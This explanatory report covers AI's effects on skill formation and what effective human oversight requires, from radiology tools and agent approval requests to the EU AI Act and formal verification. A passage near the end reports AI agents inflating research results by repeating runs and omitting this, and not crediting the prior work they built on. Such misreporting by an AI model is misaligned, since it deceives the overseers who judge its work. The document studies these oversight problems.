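Liu and colleagues reply that a skill can matter even when a machine does it better. Few adults need to add fractions by hand, but a child who can't do it will struggle with algebra. The argument is much stronger for children than for adults who have already learned the more advanced skills. It also applies only to skills that other skills build on, and nobody has shown that remembering Python syntax is one of them.

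People also need some skills, like the pilot's manual flying, for when the AI fails. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) models a firm deciding which workers to keep involved in a task that AI can do. If a worker does the task less well than the AI would, the firm loses output now, but the worker builds skill that the firm may need later. As AI improves, the firm loses more output by letting workers practise and failures become rarer, so it has less reason to keep workers in practice. Cutting back on practice can be sensible when a failure means a late report, but it is dangerous when a failure could kill someone outside the firm, because the firm may not take all of that harm into account. Another common argument is that people need the skill to oversee the AI.

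Schools have to make the same choice years in advance. *Training for Obsolescence?* (2025) used a language model to compare pairs of skills, judging which would be more exposed to AI at work and which would become easier to teach with AI. If the same skills ranked high on both measures, schools could get better at teaching skills that employers would soon need less.

### How the manner of use changes the outcome

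The effect of AI on a skill worth having seems to depend more on what people ask the assistant to do than on whether they use one. Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings of the developers who had AI and sorted 24 of those developers into six groups.

| What the developer did | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the assistant write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
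| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code alone | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Had the assistant write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Began with questions, then had the assistant write everything | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Had the assistant repeatedly fix or check the code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

The groups are tiny, and the 86% comes from two people, so combining groups gives a more reliable picture. The 12 developers in the top three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the group without AI, and the 12 in the bottom three averaged about 33%. The lowest scorers made many requests, between 5 and 15 each, but they asked the assistant to solve problems rather than explain them. Developers who retyped the assistant's code by hand scored no better than those who pasted it.

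Other experiments showed similar differences. In the second experiment by Liu and colleagues, people who said they had mainly used AI to get answers later solved 65% of the problems on their own, compared with 76% of those who had asked for hints or clarification. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* reports that, in the experiment where AI improved students' test scores, the gains were concentrated among students who had it explain concepts. Students who had it write text lost their gains when they could no longer use it.

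In all these comparisons, people chose how to use the assistant, and the more able or more interested ones may have chosen to ask for explanations. This self-selection seems to matter in the data from Liu and colleagues, where the 37 people who had AI but said they did not use it solved 89% of the final problems, compared with 77% in the control group. Neither group had used AI, so the 12-point difference must come from chance or from differences between people who ignore an assistant and people in general. It is slightly larger than the difference between those who asked for hints and those who asked for answers.

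Bastani and colleagues provide the best evidence that how people use AI affects their skills, because they randomly assigned pupils to the plain chatbot or the tutor. Having the tutor withhold the answer removed most or all of the harm, but someone using an ordinary assistant has to choose not to ask for it.

Timing probably matters too. Choudhuri and colleagues describe earlier research in which software engineering students benefited from AI when they tried by themselves first and used it once they were stuck, but ran into trouble when they used it before they understood the basics. A trainee pharmacist could work out each dose first, compare it with the assistant's, and look up the reason for any difference. The tenant may write one such letter in ten years, so she has little reason to practise and could let the assistant draft it while she reads the housing act.

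## What effective human oversight requires

If the tenant's assistant gets her letter wrong, she is the one who loses money. When a hospital uses an AI system to read brain scans, patients who never chose it bear the risk. Hospitals, employers and lawmakers often respond by assigning someone to watch the system.

### More than using or approving

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberate human activity meant to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgement, an agreed criterion or the law calls for it. "Deliberate" means that an organisation has given these people the job and trained them for it. Oversight is effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe.

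By this definition, the tenant doesn't oversee her assistant, however carefully she checks the letter, because nobody has assigned her that role. A clerk whose job is to approve letters written by an AI system has the role, but if he approves them unread, he isn't monitoring anything. In the earlier case of the landlord's agent that gave a tenant more time to pay, the office seems to have had no overseer.

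The same person can be both user and overseer. A radiologist uses an AI tool when she consults it about a scan, and oversees it when she corrects its result or reports a pattern of errors. Her oversight happens in real time, on single outputs. Gaube and colleagues add two slower layers. In systemic oversight, people look at many cases together, for example to notice that a tool's accuracy has drifted and it needs retraining. In compliance oversight, they enforce regulations and contracts.

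### Taking over, catching errors and beating both

Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding aims of oversight. The most basic is handover, in which a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. If the scan tool crashes, the radiologist has to notice and know enough about the waiting patients to continue safely. Error detection means finding wrong outputs while the system seems to be working, and deciding whether to override them. Synergy means the person and the AI together do better than either would alone, so the person also has to avoid overriding correct outputs.

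Suppose 1,000 patients have head scans and 100 of them have a bleed. An AI tool flags 90 of the bleeds, misses 10, and flags 60 patients without one, which makes 70 errors. A radiologist would make 50 errors if she read all the scans without the tool. If she instead reviews the tool's results, corrects 40 errors and overrules 25 correct results, 55 errors remain. That is fewer than the tool made, but more than she would have made without it. If she overruled only 10 correct results, 40 errors would remain, fewer than either would make alone.

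These aims differ in how good the result has to be, but a higher standard doesn't necessarily mean harder work. A driver who has seconds to take the wheel from a self-driving car may have a harder job than a radiologist looking for errors at her desk.

### Four conditions and one radiologist

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that a person is effective at oversight if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

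Gaube and colleagues give the example of a similar hospital, where an AI tool examines head scans for acute bleeding, highlights suspect regions and gives each scan a probability of bleeding. If the tool gives a low probability to a scan that shows a small bleed, a radiologist who meets all four conditions spots the bleed and corrects the report, and the patient gets treatment.

Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A radiologist lacks it if she sees a bleed and changes the report, but the emergency doctor has already sent the patient home based on the tool's result and nobody reads late corrections. Sterz and colleagues call such a choice a pseudo-option, like a stop button that doesn't work. A button that halts a whole production line is a real option, even though it may be unattractive to press.

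Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong and which action would help. Suppose the tool often misses thin bleeds close to the skull. A radiologist who doesn't know this may accept the tool's low probability of a bleed after a quick look, even though she has full authority to overrule it.

The hospital can also remove epistemic access by showing her only the scans that the tool has flagged. In the example with 1,000 patients, she would review 150 scans and could correct all 60 false alarms, but she would find none of the 10 missed bleeds. Sterz and colleagues list preselection of outputs as a help to overseers because it leaves them fewer cases to study, but it also hides any errors in the cases it leaves out. If the hospital added a random tenth of the 850 unflagged scans, she would see about one of the missed bleeds.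 That would protect few patients directly, but over many months the hospital would learn how often the tool misses bleeds.

Self-control means being able to choose any available course of action and follow through. The radiologist may know the tool's weakness and have the power to correct it, but 14 hours into a shift her attention slips and she signs the report. Monotony can have the same effect. Sterz and colleagues give the example of monitoring a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person's mind would wander. They still count split-second reactions as self-controlled, such as hitting a stop button just before a robot injures a worker.

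An overseer with fitting intentions wants to reduce the risk while giving proper weight to other people's interests. Suppose the radiologist suspects a bleed that the tool missed, but lets the result stand because her hospital rewards fast reporting and demands a written justification whenever she overrules the tool. Having to justify decisions can make overseers more attentive, but Sterz and colleagues warn that it can also discourage them from overriding a system they know to be wrong. Worse, an overseer with bad intentions can use her powers to cause harm. A racist in charge of an admissions system could mark down the applicants of colour it had ranked highly.

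Sterz and colleagues hold that the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible for reducing the risk. The radiologist whose corrections nobody reads is therefore not responsible for what happens to the patient, even if her name is on the report.

The definitions depend on vague words such as "sufficient" and "fitting". Sterz and colleagues defend the vagueness on the grounds that a factory robot and an admissions tool require different powers and knowledge. But it makes the theory hard to test, because whenever an overseer misses an error, one can say afterwards that her knowledge wasn't sufficient. The four conditions are more useful for finding gaps in an oversight arrangement than for predicting how many errors overseers will catch.

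### What an overseer has to be good at

The radiologist's employer has to give her the authority to overrule the tool, since training can't. She must still know how to use that authority. The other three conditions depend partly on her own competence.

An overseer has to know the system's typical failures. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which people who had practised on a system's errors later got better at identifying them. Knowing the failures also helps an overseer decide where to look. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to oversee an AI system that had graded 82 student answers, which left less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better when they used what they knew of the AI's strengths and weaknesses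 to look for undeserved points, or concentrated on borderline cases. The study relied on participants' own accounts, so it can't show which approach caught more errors.

She also needs to know the subject, since a list of the tool's weaknesses is little use to someone who can't recognise a bleed.

Sterz and colleagues expect conscientious people to be better at sustaining attention. But Gaube and colleagues point out that people in general are bad at long periods of passive monitoring, so employers can't prevent lapses just by choosing the right person. They can also make the work more varied and tell overseers which of their decisions were right. Overseers can learn to notice when their concentration is fading, and they need permission to stop when it does.

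Finally, an overseer has to be willing to object. This is hard when the system is usually right, colleagues are waiting and productivity targets reward quick acceptance. It is harder still when objecting would go against her other duties. Sterz and colleagues describe a manager who has to invite only the best candidates to interview and also correct unfairness in the AI system that ranks them. If correcting it means inviting candidates with lower scores, the two duties conflict. Adding a second overseer doesn't necessarily help. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to hiring, they found a risk that two overseers would each leave the problem to the other.

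### When an agent keeps asking for approval

The user of an agent may have to judge many steps towards a single result, whereas a radiologist usually judges one result per scan. Anthropic's Claude Code requires users by default to approve each action, so the typical session described earlier, with roughly 40 actions, could produce dozens of requests.

Users approve nearly all of an AI assistant's requests to run commands. *Starting from a 97% Approval Rate* (2026), an August article based on Anthropic's data, reports that users approve 97% of individual commands. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* gives a figure of 93%, perhaps from a different period or set of sessions. Neither figure is enough to justify the August article's description of these requests as "rubber stamps".

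To tell whether approval protects anyone, researchers would need to know what share of the harmful requests users reject, which the overall approval rate doesn't show. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 10 of which would do harm. A user who rejects 30 at random will stop 0.3 harmful actions on average, while a user whose 30 rejections include all the harmful requests will stop 10. Both users have an approval rate of 97%.

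Gaube and colleagues list three requirements for successful monitoring, and each can go unmet when a person oversees an AI assistant. The relevant information has to be available, but a request to delete a file may not show what the file contains. The overseer has to notice that information, which is difficult if the dangerous request comes after 32 similar-looking harmless ones. She also has to interpret it correctly, and a user who can't program may read a command carefully without understanding what it will do.

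Some harm is visible only when several steps are considered together. Suppose an agent tidying a clinic's files asks to copy the patient list into a project folder and, twenty requests later, asks to give an outside contractor access to that folder. Both requests look routine, but together they expose the patients' records. A user who saw the whole plan in advance would be more likely to notice. *Starting from a 97% Approval Rate* reports that users reject whole plans more often than single commands. This could be because people find plans easier to judge, or just because they more often want a different approach. Reviewing a plan also offers no protection if the agent later departs from it.

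Experienced users let Claude Code run without individual approvals more often than new users do, but they also interrupt it more often. They may have stopped focusing on harmless requests and started watching for signs of trouble.

Another possible explanation is complacency. Anthropic describes a "steady accumulation of trust", and trust can accumulate simply because nothing has gone wrong yet. The figures on approvals and interruptions don't include how many harmful actions each group stopped, so they can't be used to distinguish skill from complacency.

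Interrupting an agent also works only if there is time to do it. A user can stop an agent halfway through rewriting a program and restore the old version, but can't recall a sent email. It makes sense to require approval only for the few steps that are hard to undo. Two requests in a session are much easier to read properly than 40, but the software has to correctly identify which steps need approval.

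Gaube and colleagues warn that real-time oversight may not be feasible for systems made of several interacting agents. People might then have to set limits before the system starts, such as denying an agent access to a patient list so that it can't expose the list.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk. These include some systems used in education, employment, law enforcement and border control, and some that form part of regulated products such as medical devices.

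Under Article 14, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 14*, developers must design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the design must enable overseers to do the following:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
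- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system safely.

Article 26 also requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to choose overseers with the "necessary competence, training and authority" and give them the necessary support, according to the text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*.

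Sterz and colleagues find that these rules cover causal power, epistemic access and self-control, but contain little about intentions. They also note that Article 14 singles out automation bias among many relevant biases, and that it requires overseers to understand the system's output but doesn't mention its input. Awareness of automation bias may not help much by itself. The doctors in the Pakistan trial had taken a course that covered evaluating AI output, yet wrong recommendations still lowered their scores.

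These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed Articles 14 and 26 without changing their wording. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk systems in listed areas such as employment, and from 2 August 2028 to those in regulated products. According to the website SAIG, these products include medical devices, so the later date probably applies to the radiologist's tool.

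The amended Act could also exempt her tool from part of the rules, because it lets the European Commission limit Article 14 for regulated products whose own safety laws already provide at least equivalent protection. That power doesn't extend to Article 26, so the hospital would still have to appoint a competent overseer. A system on the market before the rules start will generally be covered only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

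Article 4, on AI literacy, already applies and covers ordinary AI systems as well as high-risk ones. It used to require developers and deployers to ensure that their staff had enough AI literacy. Since July 2026, they only have to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" and don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. A hospital might therefore satisfy Article 4 with a suitable course even if the radiologist learned little from it. Once Article 26 applies, that level of learning won't be enough for the person the hospital puts in charge of oversight.

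It is still unclear how anyone will show that oversight is effective in the legal sense. Developers who follow official technical standards can presume that they comply with the Act, but European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists only one such standard as published, and it covers quality management. Sterz and colleagues expect courts will have to work out what "effective" means.

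### Does putting a person in charge make AI safer?

The best-known criticism of such rules, Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), examined 41 policy documents and argued that people are often unable to provide the oversight these policies call for. Requiring it anyway can make a flawed system look acceptable and give the public a false sense of security. Sterz and colleagues acknowledge that the arrangement is also odd, because organisations often introduce an AI system expecting it to outperform their experts, then rely on those same experts to catch its mistakes.

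Oversight can also shift blame onto the overseer. If a tool misses a bleed, the hospital and the developer can point to the radiologist who signed the report, even if she had only 20 seconds per scan. Gaube and colleagues warn that overseers may become scapegoats for failures that designers or organisations caused. In an experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), overseers who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to a drone crash than those who had one. This fits the view of Sterz and colleagues that someone without power or knowledge isn't morally responsible, though an employer or a court may still blame that person.

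A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 106 experiments on human-AI performance. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The shortfall was small, at 0.23 standard deviations. It appeared in decision-making tasks, which include most oversight, while content-creation tasks had better results. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, but adding a person tended to make the results worse when the AI was better.

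This last finding is bad news for oversight of single decisions, because AI systems outperform people at more and more tasks. Later results are mixed. In the experiment by Riedl and Weidmann, people working with GPT-4o did better than either people or GPT-4o alone. The dermatologists described earlier improved with AI, but would have done better by copying all its answers.

But the meta-analysis doesn't directly test oversight. Many of the experiments gave people AI advice on a task, and few gave them the training, authority and time that Sterz and colleagues consider necessary. An average performance score can also hide the errors that matter most. In the example with 1,000 scans, suppose the radiologist finds 6 of the 10 missed bleeds, corrects none of the false alarms and adds 15 of her own. The total number of errors rises from 70 to 79, but six more patients get treatment for a bleed,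 and most hospitals would accept 15 unnecessary follow-ups for that.

People can also catch errors outside the laboratory. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied staff who screened calls to a child-maltreatment hotline with the help of an algorithm that scored each case for risk. The staff were less likely to follow the algorithm's recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even though overriding the recommendation required a supervisor's approval.

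Another approach is to give people only the cases where they are likely to help. Sterz and colleagues describe a method in which the AI proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. If the set has only one answer, the system accepts it automatically. If there are several, a person chooses among them. This made decisions more accurate for certain tasks. But nobody reviews cases where the AI's only proposed answer is wrong, so the method has the same weakness as showing the radiologist only flagged scans.

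Green proposes that institutions should have to show that people can do the oversight before relying on it. A hospital could mix old scans with known diagnoses into the radiologist's normal work. Some would contain bleeds that the tool had missed, and the tool would have read the others correctly. The hospital would then count how many of the tool's errors she caught and how many of its correct results she overturned. If she caught hardly any errors, it would need to change her working conditions, find another safeguard or stop using the tool.

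## Whether overseers must be able to do the task themselves

The radiologist would probably do well on such a test today if she read scans for years before the hospital bought the tool. A successor who trains with the tool from the first day might do much worse. That possibility lies behind a common argument about AI oversight:

1. To oversee an AI system, people have to detect its errors.
2. Detecting errors takes much of the knowledge that doing the task takes.
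3. People keep that knowledge by practising the task.
4. AI takes over the work that used to give them practice.
5. Therefore, as AI spreads, it erodes the oversight it needs.

The conclusion holds only if nothing else replaces the lost practice or makes the lost knowledge unnecessary, and that varies a great deal from task to task.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The argument is much older than AI assistants. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) applied it to the operators of automated industrial plants. She observed that designers who think operators are unreliable automate whatever they can and leave people to do the rest. The operators are left mostly with monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it goes wrong, both of which are harder than they look.

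An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly with very few actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct repeatedly. This skill fades without use, so an operator who was once experienced but has spent years monitoring may now be a beginner. When she has to take over, something has usually gone wrong and the process needs unusual handling, which takes more skill than normal operation.

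Knowledge of how the process behaves also fades without frequent use. Bainbridge argued that people acquire this knowledge only by using it and seeing whether it works. Classroom lessons without practical exercises are no substitute. She reported a concern that the operators of her day were relying on skills they had gained through years of manual control, skills that nobody could expect later generations to have.

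People also struggle to stay alert while monitoring. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

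Bainbridge's most serious objection is that even an operator who keeps in practice can't reliably judge an automatic system's decisions, which she called "an impossible task". A plant installs automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, weighing more factors, faster and by more precise criteria. The operator can't check its decisions in real time and can only decide whether they seem acceptable. But if the plant automated the decisions because human judgement wasn't good enough, that judgement is a poor test of them.

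Bainbridge reasoned from earlier studies and ran no experiment of her own. Much of her argument depends on people having to react quickly, and she concluded that people without time pressure "can be impressive problem solvers". A radiologist reviewing reports or a programmer reviewing code usually has minutes or hours, so her points about fast, smooth reactions hardly apply to them, though her points about fading knowledge and overseeing a superior system still do.

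### Oversight without spotting errors

Some safeguards work even if nobody recognises an error. Bainbridge recommended shutting a process down automatically when that is simple and cheap. For failures that unfold within seconds, she thought that a reliable automatic response was essential, and that engineers shouldn't build the plant if they couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable. Limits on what an AI agent can access also work without anyone recognising an error.

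People can also learn about errors from results. Someone who knows no meteorology can score a weather forecast by waiting a day. A hospital can follow up the patients whose scans the tool cleared, but that comes too late for anyone whose bleed it missed. Learning from results also works badly when they take decades or have many possible causes. To stop a particular error before it does harm, someone or something still has to detect it.

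### Checking can be easier than doing

A hard sudoku may take an hour to solve but only a few minutes to check. The checker makes sure that every row, column and box contains each digit from 1 to 9 and that the printed clues are unchanged, which even a child who could never solve the puzzle can do. Similarly, when an assistant cites the housing act to a tenant, she might have needed legal training to find the right section herself, but she needs much less to read it.

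People can partly check a program that they couldn't have written. If an assistant writes one that sorts a list of names, they can run it on a few lists and see whether the names come out in order with none missing. But tests cover only the cases that people try and the failures they think to look for. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with logic bugs, in which software breaks the implicit rules for how it should work. Such bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. An online shop's software can refund the same order twice without crashing, so someone has to know the rule about refunds to notice the mistake.

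Rejecting work can also take less knowledge than approving it. An outsider may notice a contradiction in a contract, and that is enough to reject it. To approve the contract, she needs to be confident that it has no serious flaws, including kinds she has never heard of. An overseer with little knowledge may therefore catch some errors and still be a poor judge of what is safe to approve.

### AI critics and non-expert judges

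If people lack the knowledge to find flaws, another AI system might point them out. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a model at OpenAI to criticise code. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred its critiques to human ones in 63% of cases, and it caught more bugs than paid human reviewers. It also reported bugs that didn't exist. Reviewers who worked with the model caught about as many bugs as it did alone, and reported fewer false ones than it did alone. These reviewers could already program, so the experiment doesn't show that a critic can replace knowledge of the subject.

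Experiments on debate came closer to testing that. Two debaters argue for different answers, and a judge who lacks the evidence picks one. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), human debaters argued about stories that the judges had not read. The judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time after hearing a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer in half of the cases. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used language models as debaters, and human judges got 88% right, compared with 60% without help.

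The models in those experiments are long out of date. A more lasting limitation is that the debaters were "experts" only because they had read the story. A judge can understand a quotation from a story at once, but most people would not understand a line from a proof in number theory.

In a later study, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), people judged disputed claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy was up to about 10% higher after a debate between two AI systems than after advice from one. Many of the judges already held strong opinions, which makes the test more realistic. But the arguments were written for ordinary readers, so the experiment can't show whether debate would help someone without training assess technical work.

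### Keeping people in practice

Employers can set aside time for practice when ordinary work doesn't provide it. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or, failing that, practise on a simulator. Operators can learn the basic behaviour of a process on a very simple simulator, and need a realistic one only to develop fast, accurate reactions. Aviation regulators have made such practice compulsory. In the United States, pilots may carry passengers only if they have made at least three take-offs and three landings in the previous 90 days.

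A hospital could have the radiologist record her own finding on 50 of every 1,000 scans before she sees the tool's result. Patients would lose nothing, because she would still see that result before signing the report. The hospital would learn how often she and the tool disagree.

Scheduled practice is for people who already have the skill. The colonoscopy studies left it unclear whether experienced doctors lose their skills, but there is stronger evidence that learners can fail to acquire them. Research on AI therefore supports Bainbridge's worry about later generations more than her worry about people who are already experts. Learners need assistance that leaves the work to them, like the tutor that gave Turkish pupils hints instead of answers.

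Automation can also free people to think. Bainbridge describes a study in which pilots using an autopilot reported planning less deeply when conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal, presumably because the autopilot was dealing with them. They planned more when the aircraft itself had an emergency, perhaps because they did not also have to fly it by hand.

Using AI need not end people's practice at the task, but someone has to fund that practice. Bainbridge pointed out that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to intervene. Practice also doesn't resolve her objection that people are poor judges of a system that outperforms them.

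### When a machine checks the proof

Formal verification can answer that objection for some tasks. Someone states a theorem, or a property that a program must have, in the formal language of a system such as Lean or Rocq. An AI system writes a proof, and a small program called a kernel checks that every step follows from fixed rules. If the kernel accepts the proof, it doesn't matter whether a human could have found it.

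Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude produced the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem in 11 days, largely on its own. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. A person reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 450 days to read it all. Because Lean checks the steps, an overseer only has to confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem and that the proof adds no extra assumptions. This takes some knowledge of Lean and mathematics, but far less than finding the proof.

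Software is a harder case, because "correct" rarely has such a short definition. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem, a formal methods company, in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs use). The project started from existing fuzz tests, which run a program on many generated inputs to detect crashes. A proof can cover every possible input, while a fuzz test can try only a tiny share of them. Even a 10-byte input has about 1.2 × 10²⁴ possible values, which would take a computer 38 billion years to test at a million per second.

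*Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports proofs that each of 239 test programs exits normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that programmers build into the code). Rocq's kernel checked the proofs, which are too long for anyone to read through. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) puts their length at 180 million lines, and *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) puts it at a billion.

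People still have to judge whether the proven property is the one that matters. The proofs assume a program that does one thing at a time, on a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux with a fixed amount of memory. They don't rule out other bugs, so an image library that turned every photograph upside down would pass as long as it exited normally. Users of a compression library may care most that unpacking a file returns the original. An overseer has to know what the library is for to notice that a no-crash proof doesn't cover this, but she doesn't have to be able to write the proof, or even the library.

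More ambitious properties take more expertise to judge. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) report that Google DeepMind's agents proved key security properties of the code behind the messaging service Signal. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof. The proofs rely on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which specify the properties and describe how the processor behaves. A reviewer reading 200 lines an hour would need 130 hours to read the trusted lines and 32,500 hours to read the proofs.

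That reviewer would have to be a specialist. One of the properties is forward secrecy, which roughly means that someone who steals today's keys still can't read earlier messages. A reviewer who had never heard of forward secrecy wouldn't notice if the specification left it out.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specification and modelling. They write for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but the Signal project is consistent with it. They describe how the head of Claude Code used a couple of short prompts to have a model formalise a piece of software, which led to 16 sets of fixes. They consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but think it does not yet show whether the code is correct. If the same model chooses a property and proves it, nobody has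 checked that the property is the right one.

People can sometimes reuse a judgement about what to prove. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes a project that translated material from Rocq to Lean. People defined once how to specify a correct translation and used that definition for every piece. The human effort stays the same however much the AI translates, but a mistake in the definition would affect every translation.

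### Research that no machine can check

Most expert work has no kernel to check it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions of two unpublished papers, one on the personas that language models take on and one on detecting when the data in a table no longer resemble what a model was built for. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days to write papers good enough for a leading conference, with $3,000 to spend on the model and separate computing time for experiments. Researchers who had spent months on the same questions for the original papers then reviewed the results.

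The agents did all the engineering, including fixing broken computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. But the reviewers scored the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. In the paper on changing data, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked and concluded that no such signal would. The reviewer called this "a huge leap". The agents succeeded at tasks where failure is obvious, as when a program crashes, but failed at judging whether an experiment answered the question.

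General training in a field may not be enough to make that judgement reliably. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments in which the NeurIPS conference had separate committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and reviewers in a second round would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Some of this disagreement is a matter of taste, but the researchers also blame reviewers who don't know the specific subject well.

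The agents also had AI critics, which raised many of the same flaws as the human experts. One pointed out that the failure of six hand-designed measures did not show that there was nothing to find. But the critics listed fatal problems alongside many minor ones, and the agents added caveats when they should have rethought the work. One outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its recommendation too much weight. A manager without expertise would have faced the same conflicting reviews and would probably have struggled to tell which criticisms mattered.

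The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended accepting either paper in about 15 rounds. Both papers were poor, so this record doesn't show whether the reviewer could tell good papers from poor ones, since a critic that rejected everything would have the same record.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the human reviewers knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. A repeat of one task with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested these two newer models and four others on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

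Overseers also have to deal with reports that make the work look better than it is. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of chip time to invent a training method for language models. The researchers compared the results with a recently published human method that neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after accounting for the fact that it slowed training. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement.

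Both models reported better results than their methods justified. They repeated nearly identical training runs, which made a good score by chance more likely. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average even when the method has no effect. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also described the models' mechanisms in detail, though these had little effect, and barely acknowledged the earlier work they were based on.

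To catch the repeated runs, an overseer needs a record of what the agent did and some knowledge of statistics, but she doesn't need to be able to invent a training method. Recognising an old idea in a new description takes knowledge of the field. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model that had probably seen the human method in training, got the best score by building on that method but didn't mention this. Owen and Bye knew what to look for because they had chosen the method as the comparison, but in ordinary research nobody has the answer in advance.

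### Where the argument holds

People could lose the ability to do a task and still reject wrong answers if there is an easy, independent test of the result, as there is for a sudoku or a theorem whose statement they understand. Overseers of machine-checked software can forget how to write the code and the proof, but they must still know what users need and which failures would hurt them. It is unclear whether people can learn this without ever having built software. If Bainbridge was right that such knowledge comes from use and feedback, they will find it hard.

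The argument is strongest where only informed judgement can tell good work from bad before it does harm. Open-ended research is one example, and others probably include a diagnosis that no further test can confirm and advice on whether to settle a lawsuit. In such work, overseers need much of what a practitioner knows.

Even there, most users don't have to be able to do the task. A hospital needs enough radiologists who can read scans unaided to audit the tool and train their successors, and it might manage with fewer than it employs today. These radiologists need regular practice, which employers or regulators will probably have to require, because it will look like a waste of time whenever the tool is working well. If the tool becomes better than all of them, practice won't be enough, and oversight will have to rely more on patients' outcomes and on limits to what the tool may decide by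 itself.

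## Whether choosing aims and taking responsibility will stay human work

Even if an AI tool reads scans better than every radiologist, somebody has to decide which outcomes count as good for patients, what the tool may do by itself, and who is responsible for a missed bleed. Many people expect this work to stay human however good AI becomes, but only some of their reasons would still hold if AI improved greatly.

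### When carrying out work becomes cheap

The scarcity argument is that when something becomes cheap, people use more of it, and the things they need alongside it become more valuable, as cheap cameras once raised the demand for film. AI makes it cheap to carry out work, but people still have to decide what to do and confirm that it was done, so these abilities should become more valuable. The argument also assumes that AI won't soon do those things cheaply.

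Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, distinguish prediction from judgement. Prediction means using known information to fill in missing information, such as whether a card payment is fraudulent. Judgement means working out how good or bad each action would be. A bank that is unsure about a payment also needs to judge how much harm it would do by refusing an honest customer or paying a thief.

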